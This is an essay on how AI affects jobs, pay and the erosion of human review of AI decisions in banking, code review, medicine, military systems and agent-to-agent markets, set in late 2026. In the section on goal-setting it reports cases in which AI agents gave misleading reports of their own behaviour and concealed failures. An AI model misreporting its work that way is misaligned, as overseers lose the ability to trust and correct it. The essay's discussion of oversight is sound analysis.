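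### Jobs reserved by law

Some work can stay with people even if AI does it better. The law can reserve jobs for people regardless of what buyers want. Courts need judges and jurors, and about a fifth of American workers hold a government license for their job. Imas adds that a lawyer's clients pay partly for someone to take responsibility for the advice.

Trammell thinks such protections are temporary. People have changed their political systems many times, from small bands to empires, and if AI could run courts and legislatures much more efficiently, the societies that allowed it would tend to outcompete the rest. This argument is more persuasive for licensed trades than for juries, because a country where businesses had to wait for a human to sign every set of accounts would lose business to its neighbors, while keeping human jurors would do little harm to its competitiveness.

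How well reserved work pays also affects how long it stays reserved. If every new building needs an engineer's signature, engineers are a bottleneck that no amount of compute can remove, and their fees can rise with the number of buildings. But the higher the fees, the more everyone else gains from changing the law. There is less pressure on work that growth doesn't depend on, which Restrepo suggests includes judging. Rules that cost little can last a long time. Oregon, for example, banned drivers from pumping their own gas in 1951 and didn't allow it statewide until 2023.

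A legal requirement also does not guarantee many jobs. If the law only requires a doctor to approve each diagnosis, one doctor could approve hundreds a day.

### The spending test

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell calculates that spending will shift toward human work fast enough to keep labor's share of income from collapsing only if each doubling of machine-made goods cuts the value of one more unit of them by more than half.

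Trammell shows how easily this could happen with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so people could live well without human services. Suppose also that the amount of human services stays at 1. When the amount of machine-made goods per person is also 1, people spend 9 percent of their money on human services. That share rises to 52 percent when the amount of machine-made goods is 5, and to almost 99 percent when it is 10, because people then have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want and would rather have more human services, such as another concert.

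The report checkers pass this test until machines can check reports, because more writing soon becomes almost worthless. The engineer passes as long as each new building needs another signature. The formula's result is most hopeful for services that people buy because a human provides them, but Trammell doubts that the formula describes the real world.

One reason people might keep spending on machine-made goods, rather than shifting to human work, is that new kinds of goods keep appearing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because competitors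 kept introducing new drinks. AI could invent new things to buy much faster than people have.

Time is another obstacle, because people who go to a concert give up whatever else they could have done that evening. Trammell observes that people who prefer driverless taxis would not take a taxi with a driver even if it were free. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might likewise turn down human performances, even free ones.

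Imas replies that labor's share may well fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. Imas argues that craftspeople lost out to factories because most buyers were too poor to pay for anything beyond a working shirt or chair, whereas today's billionaires can afford handmade clothes and art, and buy them. Trammell answers that what the rich buy today is a poor guide to the future, because they can choose only among the goods that exist today. The rich already spent more on performers than others did in the Dark Ages, yet people are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on them. Trammell has the better argument about the long run, because although higher incomes push spending toward human services, new inventions have pulled it back for a thousand years.

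Labor's share of income could still settle well above zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that it approaches zero only if machines replace people perfectly or if capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if investors always earn enough on each additional machine, and fast progress makes that harder because it soon makes last year's chips obsolete. Albrecht thinks capital's share could stop at 60 or 70 percent. Benzell and Fradkin add in their newsletter, empiricrafting, that social or physical constraints will probably keep some paid work human for centuries.

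### How much spending would be enough

Pay now makes up roughly 60 percent of national income. In an economy twice as large, workers would have the same total purchasing power if 30 percent of spending went to human work. They would need 6 percent in an economy ten times as large, and 0.6 percent in one a hundred times as large. Trammell estimates that pay in arts, entertainment and recreation is already just under 0.6 percent of GDP in the United States. If a share that small held steady while the economy grew a hundredfold, it could support everyone who now lives on wages.

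Such growth would take about 230 years at 2 percent a year, or about 18 years at 30 percent. The hardest period would come earlier, if machines displaced most workers before output had grown much. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational sectors, a little under a third of all workers. But many of them have their jobs because machines can't yet do the work, not because customers insist on a person. The money might also go to a few stars. And being able to buy more machine-made goods would not help much with rent if land became expensive.

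Workers' wages would depend mostly on how much the owners of the machines spend on human work. Patel points out that workers who serve one another also buy machine-made goods, so some of their money goes to the owners. Suppose workers spend a fifth of their income on one another's services, and owners spend a twentieth of theirs on human work. Total wages W and owners' income R then satisfy W = 0.2W + 0.05R, so wages equal 6.25 percent of owners' income. If owners double their spending on human work, wages double too. If owners put all their money into more robots, as Trammell thinks the most ambitious of them might, workers can still trade with one another, but they earn nothing to spend on machine-made goods.

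## What jobs and pay show by late 2026

In November 2026 the best AI system could complete about two fifths of the freelance projects in a demanding test of paid work, yet only 4.0 percent of the American labor force was unemployed. Both can be true because employers need most workers to do more than complete well-described projects.

### Freelance projects as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do jobs that clients have already paid freelancers to do. It uses 240 projects, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings and video games. Half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The AI receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds only if they think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good, so a nearly finished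 project counts as a failure.

In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. A little over a year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model succeeded on 41.3 percent at high effort, and that three other models succeeded on 17.9 to 21.3 percent.

That is very fast progress, but the index leaves out work that depends on talking with clients or colleagues, so it does not show that AI can do 41 percent of all jobs, or even of all remote jobs. Clients also can't tell in advance which projects will succeed. A client who gives an AI ten projects will get about four acceptable results, but must pay a person to identify them and a freelancer to do the other six.

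### How many firms and workers use AI

A quarter of American business establishments now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), an article about Goldman Sachs research. The share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. It exceeds 60 percent in computing and publishing, while growth in adoption has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not comparable. A shop that uses AI to write advertisements and a company that has automated its call center are also counted the same way in the survey.

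In the polling firm Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent said they used it daily. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), a survey of managers by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Most firms therefore either use AI too little to change their profits or have not yet reorganized their work around it.

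### Employment, participation and pay

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes this to 178,000 people leaving the labor force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. The official rate generally counts people without work only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks, so it falls when people give up looking. This is a weakness in any plan to start payments once unemployment passes a threshold.

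The participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, fell to 61.8 percent. The share with a job was 59.3 percent, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Both measures include people who have given up looking for work, but they also fall as the population ages. Economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says job growth has averaged 47,000 a month over the last three months, which is enough to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net immigration.

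Carl Weinberg, another economist, went further, telling clients that the report was "awesomely strong" because employers want more workers than they can find. The pay figures fit this poorly, since pay usually rises faster than prices when workers are scarce. Over the year, hourly wages rose by 3.0 percent while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 percent less.

Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, Xinhua reports, or about half a percent more jobs over a year. Real hourly pay fell 0.7 percent, so workers' total pay barely changed after inflation. If the economy grew at all, labor's share of income probably fell. This rough estimate could be wrong because hourly wages leave out health insurance and many bonuses, and because consumer prices can rise faster than the prices of what a country produces. A small decline would also continue an earlier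 trend, since labor's share in American business was already falling before today's AI.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the layoffs that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. According to the firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), employers announced 75,321 layoffs in November, up 71 percent from October. But they announced 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, 41 percent fewer than in the same period a year earlier.

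Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November and 142,393 since January, about a fifth of the year's total, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). For comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

The monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to be a measure of what AI can do. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October, and almost 21,000 in November. Swings this large suggest that a few large companies' announcements drive the count. Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

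The count can be too high because employers choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer automation to weak sales as an explanation. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI that does not do those workers' jobs. Companies worldwide are investing more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has said that the money for jobs is going to AI whether or not AI takes over the jobs. The count can also be too low, because it misses companies that leave vacancies unfilled or let teams shrink as people quit.

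Challenger, quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), notes that in November insurers and makers of consumer goods were also citing AI as a reason for layoffs, and were connecting it to long-term plans for how they will work. Until then, mostly technology companies had given this reason.

### Goldman Sachs's estimates

Goldman's economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs keep their own count of layoffs that companies attribute to AI, which reached 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. Their count has the same weaknesses as Challenger's. The bank's statistical model is more useful because it is also meant to count jobs that employers never filled. As of June, it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Over a year, that adds up to less than 0.1% of all American jobs.

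Dong and Briggs find the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. They also estimate that since 2022, construction work connected to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the general trend in construction. This growth doesn't cancel out the losses, because few graphic designers can become electricians quickly and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

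People who lose a job in an occupation exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and workers aged 35 and over are affected most, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026).

Briggs expects much larger effects later. According to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Goldman's forecast implies that roughly 15 million Americans could lose their jobs to AI. Briggs finds that companies have historically put off layoffs from automation until a recession. If they do so again, the small number of layoffs in 2026 is a poor measure of how many workers firms could already do without.

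### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns early-career workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compare how employment in each fifth has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

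Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that in June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed occupations. For every 100 workers of that age in November 2022, there were 89 in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and 110 in the other three fifths. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. They find no such gap among experienced workers, and no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

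Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and base pay has changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not in those where they mostly work with it. They classified the occupations using data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. A likely reason for the fall among young people is that AI has learned what textbooks and manuals teach, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, while experienced workers also know things they learned on the job.

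Several other explanations are possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which may have hurt the same occupations, and remote work may have made junior jobs easier to move elsewhere. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for each explanation. It includes only firms that ADP's records cover from 2018.

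| Allowing for | Shortfall (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Work from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Education explains about half of the shortfall, remote work little, and interest rates almost none. The shortfall that remains after accounting for all three is less than about twice its standard error, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

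The main dispute is over how to read the education result. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the 19 percent figure greatly exaggerates AI's effect. But if AI replaces people by doing what they learned in college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second reading.

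A general slowdown in hiring is another possible explanation, because it hurts people who don't yet have a job more than people who do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms have cut hiring of young people in exposed occupations by more than this would explain. They also acknowledge that the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations was already widening at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they add that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the calculation. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

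Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence in the government's monthly household survey that AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. They compared the unemployment rate of graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years, because graduates always have the most trouble finding work in summer. The rate did not jump, nor did it rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking makes the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

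Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a shop manager lowers employment in an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also leave out people who are still studying, so they don't count a graduate who responds to a bad job market by starting another degree. Together, the studies suggest that AI has so far affected which jobs young people get more than whether they get one.

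### More code, but not much more software

Programming shows that a large gain in one kind of work may add little to the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

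Weak links would produce this result. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and make it work with existing systems, and faster coding does not speed up those steps. In the economy of writers and checkers described earlier, 180 percent more writing with the same amount of checking would raise the number of finished reports by 47 percent. The actual increase in releases was smaller than that. Some of the additional code may also have been worth little, since people write more code when it takes less effort. Users also have limited time to try new programs.

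AI may even lengthen the working day. The workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI on the job work 90 minutes more a day than people who don't (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). Busy people may be more likely to use AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI adds work, but it does make it harder to argue that firms are laying people off because AI has left those workers with nothing to do.

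### What a general replacement of labor would look like

In an ordinary disruption, workers in the automated occupations lose jobs or pay, but they can move to occupations where demand is growing. Labor's share of income may dip, but it doesn't keep falling. If machines were replacing labor in general, changing occupations would no longer help. Real pay would stall in nearly every occupation while output grew faster than before, and labor's share would fall year after year.

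Unemployment might stay low throughout. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, people keep working, but their pay stops rising with output. A falling labor share is therefore a better sign of general replacement than rising unemployment, but only if output is also growing unusually fast. Otherwise, a fall in real pay could just as well come from inflation or a weak economy.

This pattern had not appeared by late 2026. Real pay had fallen slightly, but Lichtenberg describes AI's effect on the economy so far as more a boom in investment than in productivity. Even in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent between late 2022 and June 2026. The employment losses among young workers look like an ordinary disruption that has begun with reduced hiring.

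However, these figures would give little warning of a sudden change. The payroll records end in June, five months before an AI reached 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Pay is also a poor early signal. A high salary in 2026 could mean that an experienced programmer has a long career ahead, or that they are the last bottleneck in an otherwise automated process.

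## How decisions pass from people to machines

A bank that begins to use AI for lending might at first let software score each application while a loan officer decides. Later the software decides and the officer approves the decision. Then loans go out automatically unless an officer stops one. Finally the bank no longer consults the officers, and they learn about its loans from the quarterly reports.

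A bank's loan officer is out of the loop once they can intervene but no longer have to approve each loan, because loans then go out even if they are busy or asleep. The bank may still call this "human oversight", as it did when the officer approved every loan. It may also automate only some decisions, for example by lending to students automatically while a committee still decides on loans to property developers.

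### How approval becomes a formality

If a bank officer works eight hours a day approving decisions made by software, 100 decisions leave nearly five minutes for each. A thousand leave 29 seconds, and 10,000 leave less than three seconds, which is too little to read an application. To spend five minutes on each of the 10,000 decisions, the bank would need about 104 officers, who would cost almost $42,000 a day at $50 an hour. If the software gets 1 percent of decisions wrong and the officers catch half of those mistakes, the bank pays about $830 for each mistake caught. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, it pays about $8,300, so review becomes harder to justify as the software improves, even if the officers work as carefully as before.

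A bank that lends without human review saves the reviewers' wages and can answer in seconds. Borrowers in a hurry will go there, so a competing bank has a reason to drop its own human review even if its managers would rather keep it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's next step stop paying attention to what they approve. These people usually have to judge the agent's work while finishing a task of their own. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. The paper connects this to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to take over when they have to.

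*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process inside a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told each engineer to use AI to complete twice as many code changes. By April 2026 AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

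| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved without comment about twice as many as before. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through with only an AI's approval, where it had previously required a person's.

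The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. This suggests that much of the lost review had been catching few mistakes, at least of the kind that show up quickly. He and his colleagues caution that their measures would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain.

Using AI to review code does not necessarily save people time either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that it had removed the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. But teams with the most code to review may be the most likely to try it, so the survey can't show how much worse off they would be without it.

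Fear of being blamed can also lead people to defer. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. When an AI had flagged the problem, 72.9 percent of jurors sided with the patient over a missed brain bleed and 78.7 percent over a missed lung cancer. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or when jurors were told how often the AI was wrong. A radiologist who knows that jurors judge this way has a reason to follow the AI, or to order another scan, even when confident that the AI is wrong.

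### Does a person still improve the result?

A reviewer corrects some of a machine's mistakes but also overturns some decisions that were right. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a human reviewer corrects half of a machine's wrong decisions and spoils 1 percent of its right ones. If the machine gets 10 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong, the reviewer corrects 500 and spoils 90. If it gets 1 percent wrong, the same reviewer corrects 50 and spoils 99. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad. Where one mistake could be a disaster, a reviewer who stops it may be worth having even if they spoil many other decisions.

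Experiments have produced the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better partner alone, according to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Compared with the better partner alone, working together raised performance by 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lowered it by 0.54 where the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The AI in these experiments is now old, so the averages are a poor guide to 2026. It matters more that the result depended on which partner was stronger, because AI has since become the stronger one in many more tasks.

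In medicine, an early trial found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Access may have helped so little because the doctors did not know how to use it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. They tested it on 70 physicians. Doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary reference sources, 82 percent when they answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, and 85 percent when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the paper's results and 90 percent in its abstract. Neither score differed significantly from those of the doctors who used it.

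Better design had removed most of the loss, but this did not show that the doctors added anything. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percent better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who committed to an answer first, although answering first might be expected to encourage independent thinking. The AI's answers may not have been independent either, because it appeared to be influenced by the doctors' answers even though its instructions told it to ignore them at first.

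Later studies found similar results. In *RareLens* (2026), doctors performed much better with the help of an AI system for rare diseases, but still worse than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several trials and finds that doctors with AI usually outperform doctors without it, but do not necessarily outperform the AI alone.

The best evidence for keeping doctors involved comes from a study in which researchers combined the answers of doctors and AI models, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the study, which covered more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed several doctors and several AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and machines made different mistakes that partly canceled out. Different mistakes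 are not enough when one partner is much weaker, because its answers add more errors than they correct. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined predictions about how new ventures would fare, and adding the best human's predictions to the best model's brought no improvement.

By that reasoning, people should have the most to add where they and AI are about equally good, and forecasting recently reached that point. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots, on a scale where zero means a draw. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap so small that it could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have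 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from a separate test.

Those contests set people against machines, whereas *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied people who used AI. On its measure of error, people alone scored 14.7, the best AI models alone 4.6, and a market benchmark 3.5. People who worked closely with the AI throughout matched or beat the market. Those who handed the question to the AI, or only validated its answer, did much worse than the market. The people who worked closely with the AI were also more intellectually humble, so telling everyone to work that way might not have the same effect. The result still weakens the case for employing people to approve AI decisions, because those who mainly checked the AI's answers added little.

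People still have better judgment than AI models in some areas. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for other people. In November, Sarah Wang published a rerun with newer models, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. Models may do poorly at this because it can take years to learn whether a research idea was good, which leaves little to train on. The test also counts the experts' opinion as the right answer, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points too.

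### Setting goals without checking the steps

Choosing what to work on is a different job from checking how the work was done. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since student days and steered the company's AI, Claude, toward combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then found much of the argument faster than Alpöge could have.

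The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that machine checks of the whole proof, including one by a second, independently written program, found no errors. People were slower to understand the proof. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft guide for mathematicians was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

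Mathematicians could accept the result anyway, because they needed only to read the five theorems at the end and confirm that these match the hypothesis. People who could no longer check the steps could still usefully choose the problem and make sure that the result answered it. Both were possible because mathematicians can state the goal exactly and a program that had no part in finding the proof can verify it.

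The software company that He and colleagues studied had a much vaguer goal. Its chief technology officer wanted more productive engineers and measured productivity by the number of code changes each one completed. After ten months that number had almost doubled, but it didn't show that people had stopped examining much of the code, or measure what the additional code was worth. A manager who sees only the figure they asked for can be pleased with it and know very little about what the machines are doing.

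Shareholders have long set goals for companies without checking each step managers take, because auditors examine the accounts, courts punish fraud, and dissatisfied owners can sell their shares. These safeguards would be weaker if auditors depended on the same AI systems as the companies they audit. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases in which AI agents gave misleading reports of their own behavior, some of which concealed failures.

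Most people who are good at setting goals learned by doing the steps themselves, as Alpöge did. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI does their work, fewer people will know enough to ask for the right thing, or to notice when they didn't get it.

In mathematics and other fields where results can be tested independently, people can therefore keep setting goals even when they no longer check each step. Their role in setting goals is much less secure in business and government. But people do not need to be more skilled than the machine to decide what they want, as a patient does when choosing between a longer life and a less painful one. A superintelligent doctor could predict the choice and explain the consequences better than anyone, but that would not give it the right to choose for the patient.

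### When the law requires a person

Company law often reserves top positions for humans. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a "natural person". Germany requires the same of everyone on a company's management board, and Britain requires at least one human director. These rules allow a board to follow an AI's recommendation every time, but the directors keep the power to refuse, and shareholders can sue them. Boards make few decisions and have weeks to prepare, so the requirement barely slows a company down and is likely to last.

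Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but the person affected can usually still demand that a human review the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a loan officer merely confirm what the score implies.

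The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit and policing. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system, and must stay alert to their own tendency to trust it. When a system identifies somebody from a distance by their face or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Both the Parliament and the member states backed those dates in 2026.

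Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers should be able to do, with little on whether they realistically can. A person with three seconds for each decision can have the legal power to override it but no chance of knowing when to. Limiting how many decisions one person may approve in a day would address this more directly, but it would be expensive, so firms would have the same reason to fight it as they now have to cut review.

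Companies can also design AI systems to stay under human control. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Its models would have to let people shut them down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is voluntary, and it protects people's power to stop a machine more than their part in everyday decisions.

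Requiring human involvement matters most in military decisions, but speed also makes the requirement hardest to keep there. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement from the talks included this. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drawing up rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to do this, and *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that governments left open whether the rules will be binding.

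Even a binding promise to keep humans "involved" could mean very different things. For decades, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow to approve each shot. An officer decides when to switch the system on, which is a form of involvement. If both sides in a war made more of their decisions at that speed, people would choose when to start but have little say in what happened next.

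### AI agents that trade with one another

Markets could move beyond human oversight in the same way. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to buy, sell and negotiate with one another on behalf of people and companies. For example, two people's assistants might try to book the same hotel room for the same night. If one person cares most about the beach and the other about bus connections, the assistants could agree that one of them gives up the room in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user wants more.

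A person could approve that deal, but not every step that led to it. If the assistants exchanged 100 offers a second for ten minutes, a person reading one offer a second would need almost 17 hours to read all 60,000. An assistant that waited for its user to approve each offer would lose the room to one that didn't. Tomašev and colleagues call such fast bargaining high-frequency negotiation, after high-frequency trading, in which programs already buy and sell shares within fractions of a second.

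In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and American share indexes fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. A five-second pause in trading of an important futures contract helped stop the fall. The exchange's software imposed the pause automatically, under a rule that people had written in advance. At such speeds, people can still decide which rules apply, but they have to do so before trading starts.

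How much damage a crash among AI agents could do depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call permeability, meaning how easily events in the agents' economy affect the human one. To reduce permeability, agents could trade in their own currency, with limits on how quickly anyone can exchange it for dollars. A completely sealed economy would be safe but useless, because agents in it couldn't do things for people such as book a real hotel room. Tomašev and colleagues think that, on the present course, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident, because no single company or government controls how open it becomes.

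Even without a crash, some users would do better than others. In early experiments, more capable assistants negotiated better deals for the people they represented. Human negotiators differ in skill too, but a better assistant's small advantage in each deal would add up over thousands of negotiations a day.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time or access to data. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody afterwards would rather have what somebody else got. Equal budgets would keep the rich from outbidding everyone, but would not make the assistants equally good at bidding, and people without an assistant would need another way to have their wishes counted.

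## Who would own the gains if nothing were done

If pay stops rising with output, the gains from growth go to whoever owns the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell and Patel argue that ownership would then become ever more concentrated unless governments redistributed on a large scale. They expect that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who saved the most.

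### Who owns what today

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A country where a quarter of the people shared all the wealth equally and the rest had none would score 0.75. Trammell and Patel give the same figure for wealth in the United States, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.9 or more for stock ownership.

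The richest 1 percent of American households held 32.5 percent of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989 (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). The next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, the next 40 percent 28.8 percent, and the poorest half 2.3 percent. These shares would produce a Gini coefficient of 0.75 even if wealth were equal within each group, so the real figure must be higher. Stocks and mutual funds are even more concentrated, with the top 1 percent holding 50.9 percent and the poorest half 0.6 percent, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

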